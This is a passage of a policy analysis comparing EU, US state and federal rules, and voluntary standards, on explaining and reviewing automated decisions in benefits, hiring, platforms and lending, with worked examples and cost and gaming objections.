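The EU's AI Act regulates systems by risk, and its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Article 86 covers decisions that organisations base on the output of most systems on this list. A person who thinks such a decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if the decision wasn't fully automated. But the article gives her no right to have anyone reconsider it. The carer would learn why the office suspended her payment, but she would need another law to get it back.

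Article 85 of the EU AI Act lets anyone who suspects a breach of the Act complain to the authority that supervises AI products. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but the article doesn't entitle complainants to a ruling on their cases.

Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) reports that, under the 2026 amendment known as the Omnibus, the principal duties for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. Articles 85 and 86 belong to a different chapter, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026. People may therefore already have the right to an explanation, but the record-keeping and oversight duties that would help an organisation produce a good one come later. An organisation might argue that nobody can enforce Article 86 until the rules for high-risk systems apply.

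Those later duties include some review of systems. Suppliers will have to collect data on how their systems perform in use, and organisations that use a system will have to suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk. The data could include appeals, but the Act leaves suppliers to plan what to collect. If the supplier of the fraud model counted every paid demand as a correct detection, its monitoring would miss the same harm that the approval test missed.

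### Online platforms

The Digital Services Act applies whether software or a person made the decision. Under Article 17, a platform that removes a post or restricts an account has to give reasons and disclose any use of automation. Article 20 gives the user at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, and the platform can't leave it entirely to software. Small companies are generally exempt.

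Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to a certified independent body, which normally has 90 days to decide. The platform must cooperate in good faith but doesn't have to follow the ruling. This helps explain why so few users who won against Meta at User Rights got what they wanted.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish how many complaints they received and how often they reversed their decisions. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks their services pose to fundamental rights, including risks from their moderation software, at least once a year. A high reversal rate would be obvious evidence for that assessment, but the Act sets no reversal rate above which a platform must make changes.

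### A directive that reaches the software

The Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. Suppose a courier takes an unusually long route because a bridge is closed, and the app withholds the courier's pay because its designers treat such routes as a sign of cheating.

Under Article 11, she can ask for an explanation and a review, and the platform must give a precise, reasoned answer in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or, if it can't, compensate her. It must also take steps to avoid such decisions in future, including, "if appropriate", changing the system or stopping its use. Other couriers who reach the closed bridge should then get paid without having to appeal.

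Article 10 requires the platform to evaluate, at least every two years and with workers' representatives involved, how its automated systems' individual decisions affect workers. If the platform finds a high risk of discrimination, or finds that decisions infringed people's rights, it again has to consider modifying or abandoning the system. The article also says that a human must make any decision to suspend or close an account.

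This is close to the connection that the benefits office lacked, and it takes only one wrong decision, not hundreds of appeals. The platform judges what is appropriate until a court or inspector disagrees. A decision that was harsh but infringed no right wouldn't trigger the duty. A directive works mainly through national laws, which member states had to pass by 2 December 2026, so what the courier can do depends on how her country has written and enforces its law.

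### Colorado's human review

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed in May 2026, contains one of the most detailed definitions of a case review. It applies to businesses that use software to influence important decisions about jobs, housing, loans, education and similar matters. Suppose our carer applies for a job in Denver, a ranking tool marks her down for gaps in her employment, and the employer rejects her. The employer has 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's part in it. She can then ask for corrections to wrong personal data and for "meaningful human review".

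The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, and have enough information to understand the tool's purpose, limits and main factors. The reviewer must also consider the relevant primary evidence available and may not simply default to the tool's output. Such a review would let the carer explain the gaps. But the carer's right to correction lets her correct facts, such as a wrong employment date, and not opinions, predictions or scores.

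Colorado's law applies even if a manager made the final choice. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) gives the example of a manager who mostly interviews the candidates a tool ranked highest. The rankings may count as influencing the outcome. An employer using the same tool in Europe could more easily argue that a human made the decision.

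The Colorado Department of Law adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the adopted text, under which AI "may not assist" in the review of an adverse decision. The employer has to confirm a request for review within 10 days and finish the review within 45. Duane Morris (2026) describes an earlier draft that also would have required, whenever feasible, a reviewer who had not made the original decision and did not work under the person who had. That draft would have suspended the adverse decision during the review where possible.

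A company can refuse a review that isn't "commercially reasonable". National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) lists the factors as the potential harm to the person, the cost, the technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff. The company has to support its refusal with specific evidence, which is better for the applicant than having to prove that a review would be affordable. The staffing factor still creates a bad incentive, because a company that replaced most of its recruiters with a ranking tool could truthfully say that it has few qualified people left to review the tool's decisions.

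Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required more at the system level, but it never took effect. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) explains that it would have required reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, a risk management programme, annual impact assessments and a report to the attorney general within 90 days of finding a problem. The new law drops all four requirements. Companies must keep records for three years to prove that they complied, so an investigator could in principle find a pattern in their reviews, but companies don't have to look for one themselves.

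The attorney general doesn't have to look for systemic problems either, unlike the head of Australia's new tribunal. From 2028, the attorney general must tell the legislature each year how many enforcement actions he has brought and how many companies he gave time to fix a violation, but not how many people requested reviews or won them.

### Who can enforce the Colorado law, and when

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce these duties, and people can't sue under the new law. If he thinks a violation can be fixed, he generally has to give the company 60 days to fix it before taking action, unless the company acted knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need the equivalent of 0.4 more full-time employees.

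A court order currently limits even this. The AI company xAI sued over the 2024 law, and the US Department of Justice joined the case in April 2026. On 27 April, with the parties' agreement, the court barred the attorney general from enforcing either law over violations that occur before it rules on xAI's request for an injunction or within 14 days after that ruling. A company that wrongly refuses a review in early January 2027 may therefore never face a penalty for it.

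Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) says that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules, which would be until 17 December, to make its request, and that it may decide not to. The order doesn't strike down the law, which still takes effect on 1 January.

The Colorado law would not help carers at the benefits office even if the attorney general could enforce it immediately. It covers decisions about public benefits, but it applies only to those "doing business" in the state. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that the department interprets the law as not applying to state and local governments, but encourages them to comply voluntarily. The law also excludes activities that use technology to prevent fraud, and this exclusion probably covers the fraud model.

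### California's choice between an opt-out and an appeal

California's privacy regulations will apply from 1 January 2027 to companies that use software to replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in important decisions. They will have to tell people beforehand, explain the software's logic and output to anyone who asks, and let people opt out.

Under California's rules, a business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human with the authority to overturn the decision. According to National Law Review's *Deadline Approaches for Complying With California Rules on Automated Decision-making Technology*, the rules also include narrower exceptions for some hiring and work allocation if the software serves its purpose without unlawful discrimination.

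Somebody who opts out of an automated loan decision avoids the model's mistakes, but the lender doesn't learn about those mistakes. If she appeals instead, she has to suffer the mistake first, but the lender gets evidence that the model was wrong. A lender might prefer appeals because it wants to improve its model, or because it expects few people to use them.

A company can also avoid having to offer an opt-out or an appeal by involving a human from the start. Taft's *Reminder* (2026) sets out the test: the person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it alongside other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If she does all this, the software no longer counts as replacing human judgement. The exemption makes sense if she has the facts, but a loan officer who carefully studied an inaccurate file could refuse an applicant in good faith, and these rules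 would then give the applicant no right to appeal.

Companies that use such software also have to assess its risks, which is a form of system review. The regulations don't require a new assessment when a decision is overturned. The attorney general and the state's privacy agency share enforcement, with fines in 2025 and 2026 of up to $2,633 per violation, or $7,988 for an intentional one.

A separate California law, SB 947, will cover discipline and dismissal at most private and public employers from 1 July 2027. An employer may not rely solely on software for these decisions. If it relies mainly on software, a human has to corroborate the decision. According to an article in the National Law Review, this person can use either the data the software used or other information, such as personnel files.

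A reviewer who checks the same data as the software will often make the same mistake. Suppose a warehouse's software recommends dismissing a packer because her scanner recorded long idle periods. A manager who checks the scanner's log will see the same idle periods. The packer knows that the scanner was broken, but the law doesn't require anyone to ask her before the dismissal. Afterwards she gets a notice with a contact for questions, and she can request a description of the data. Her questions could prompt the employer to reconsider, but she can't require it to. She can't claim lost wages under this law either, but she can pursue civil penalties of $500 per violation on the state's behalf.

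### Federal guidance

No general American statute gives people a right to contest automated decisions. The main federal guidance, the White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21, applies to federal agencies' own AI. It covers uses whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects, such as one about access to a government service. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices. They must, where appropriate, give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, and they can use an existing appeals process for this. They must also monitor the system for adverse effects and stop using it if it doesn't meet the minimum practices, unless a senior official grants a waiver.

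An agency that followed the memorandum carefully could notice a pattern in its appeals and stop the system. But the memorandum doesn't require the monitoring to include appeals, and it doesn't cover state and local benefits offices.

Medicare has more specific rules. Since 2024, private Medicare Advantage insurers have had to consider the individual patient's circumstances when deciding whether care is necessary, and must base the decision on them. The agency in charge has said this also applies when insurers use an algorithm. A patient can cite the rule in an appeal if an insurer ends her nursing care because similar patients usually go home after 17 days.

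The federal government has also tried to limit what states can require. Executive Order 14365, from December 2025, directed the Department of Justice to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In a proposed policy statement, the Federal Trade Commission argues that some state restrictions affecting the accuracy of AI output may conflict with federal law. Legal 500 reports that the statement was still a proposal as of mid-October 2026.

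### Two voluntary standards that ask for learning

Unlike most of these laws, NIST's framework recommends, in item MEASURE 3.3, that organisations set up ways for users and affected communities to report problems and appeal outcomes, and that these be "integrated into AI system evaluation metrics". The reason, according to the official guidance copied in myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-3.3*, is that the people who build and run a system may not be able to see many of its effects. The guidance suggests sorting appeals by type and analysing how often people make them and what the outcomes are. The findings then feed into other items of the framework on monitoring, change and shutting systems down.

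How an organisation includes appeals in its metrics matters, because a penalty for each successful appeal can reward it for making appeals harder. Suppose the benefits office subtracts a penalty from its score each time a carer wins. The wrongly flagged carers who don't win add €460,000 to the score, so with 80 wins the penalty would have to be €5,750 each to cancel that out, more than eleven times the €500 refund. If the office then made appeals harder and wins fell to 40, it would avoid €230,000 in penalties and €20,000 in refunds. The guidance partly addresses this problem by also suggesting that organisations measure how many people take part in feedback and how many know that they can.

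Principle 31 of the UN Guiding Principles lists criteria for an effective complaint procedure outside the courts, such as being accessible, predictable and transparent. Under criterion (g), the procedure should also be "a source of continuous learning". The commentary recommends regularly analysing the frequency, patterns and causes of complaints to change the policies or practices behind them.

Both standards are voluntary, and there is little evidence that organisations use them in this way. The consultancy BSR applied the UN criteria when it advised Facebook on the design of the Oversight Board, and the Board's ruling on the breast cancer post later led to better software, so at least one company has learned from a complaint procedure. But Dai and colleagues knew of no aggregated reporting scheme in mainstream use for an AI system, and one would expect a few if organisations were widely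 following MEASURE 3.3.

The law can give companies a reason to follow a voluntary standard. Colorado's 2024 law would have given companies a defence if they followed a framework such as NIST's and found and fixed the violation themselves, for instance through user feedback. Jones Walker points out that Colorado's new law no longer rewards these steps. Texas's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, does offer a defence to companies that substantially comply with NIST's guidance.

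### The objection from cost

Businesses say these rules cost too much and arrive too quickly. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) says in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that Colorado never published a quantitative estimate of compliance costs. The Chamber asked for at least a year after the final rules, a grace period, or staged deadlines starting with human review. Other groups, including banks and technology companies, also asked for changes and more time, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

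The request for more time is reasonable. The department adopted the rules six weeks before the law takes effect, and a rushed company may produce a review that is mostly a formality. But the critics are partly responsible for the missing estimate. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page, anyone could request a cost-benefit analysis within five days of the draft's publication. Five days is short, but a national business federation could have met the deadline.

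CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, objects that Colorado's law covers too many decisions. Colorado counts any output that is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome, while California covers only software that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. CCIA warns that Colorado's lower threshold could disrupt routine operations and leave companies with different duties in different states. But California's threshold would leave out many decisions by managers who see a ranking and mostly follow it. The consumer groups EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay urged Colorado to strengthen its rules.

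The cost of review depends mainly on how many people ask for it. Suppose an employer rejects 5,000 applicants a year with a tool that saves $5 per rejection, or $25,000 in total, and a proper review costs $60. If 2% of those applicants ask for a review, the reviews cost $6,000, and the tool still saves money. If half of them have AI assistants that automatically request a review after every rejection, the reviews cost $150,000, which is more than the tool saves. This could become a serious problem, and laws need a way to deal with it. The GDPR lets organisations refuse requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive. The employer could also look for a common fault in similar requests instead of treating each as new.

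Public agencies add that money spent on hearings isn't available for benefits. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court considered whether the Constitution requires officials to hold a hearing before they stop someone's disability benefits. It weighed the person's interest, the risk of error and how much another safeguard would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost. It decided that a hearing afterwards was enough.

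The case also shows how easily an agency can underestimate the risk of error. The court was given reversal rates ranging from 58.6% of certain appealed decisions to 3.3% of all decisions. It warned against relying on bare statistics, but still took the overall error rate to be the share of all refusals that were reversed. The benefits office did the same when it claimed that only 8% of its refusals were wrong. Before an agency argues that hearings prevent too few mistakes to justify their cost, it should check a sample of the refusals nobody appealed.

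### The objection from gaming

Agencies and companies also worry that people will use explanations to cheat, as a dishonest claimant might if she could test the fraud model. The Colorado law accommodates this concern by excluding fraud prevention and by not requiring a company to disclose anything that would compromise a fraud programme required by law.

This is a good reason to limit what people learn about a model, but a weak reason to deny them a review. The carer can show her payslips without seeing the model's weights, and the reviewer can compare them with her employer's records without telling her how the score works. A court or regulator can also examine the model confidentially, as the Court of Justice proposed for trade secrets.

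Organisations can game the rules too. In Colorado, an employer can avoid the law's duties by showing that the tool didn't materially influence a decision. Staney reports that the evidence can include a decision that went against the tool's output, and proof that the manager had enough time, authority and other information. An employer could therefore tell managers to overrule the tool occasionally in minor cases and keep the records. Regulators would learn more by measuring how often managers disagreed with the tool when it was wrong, using test cases like those suggested for the benefits office's reviewers.
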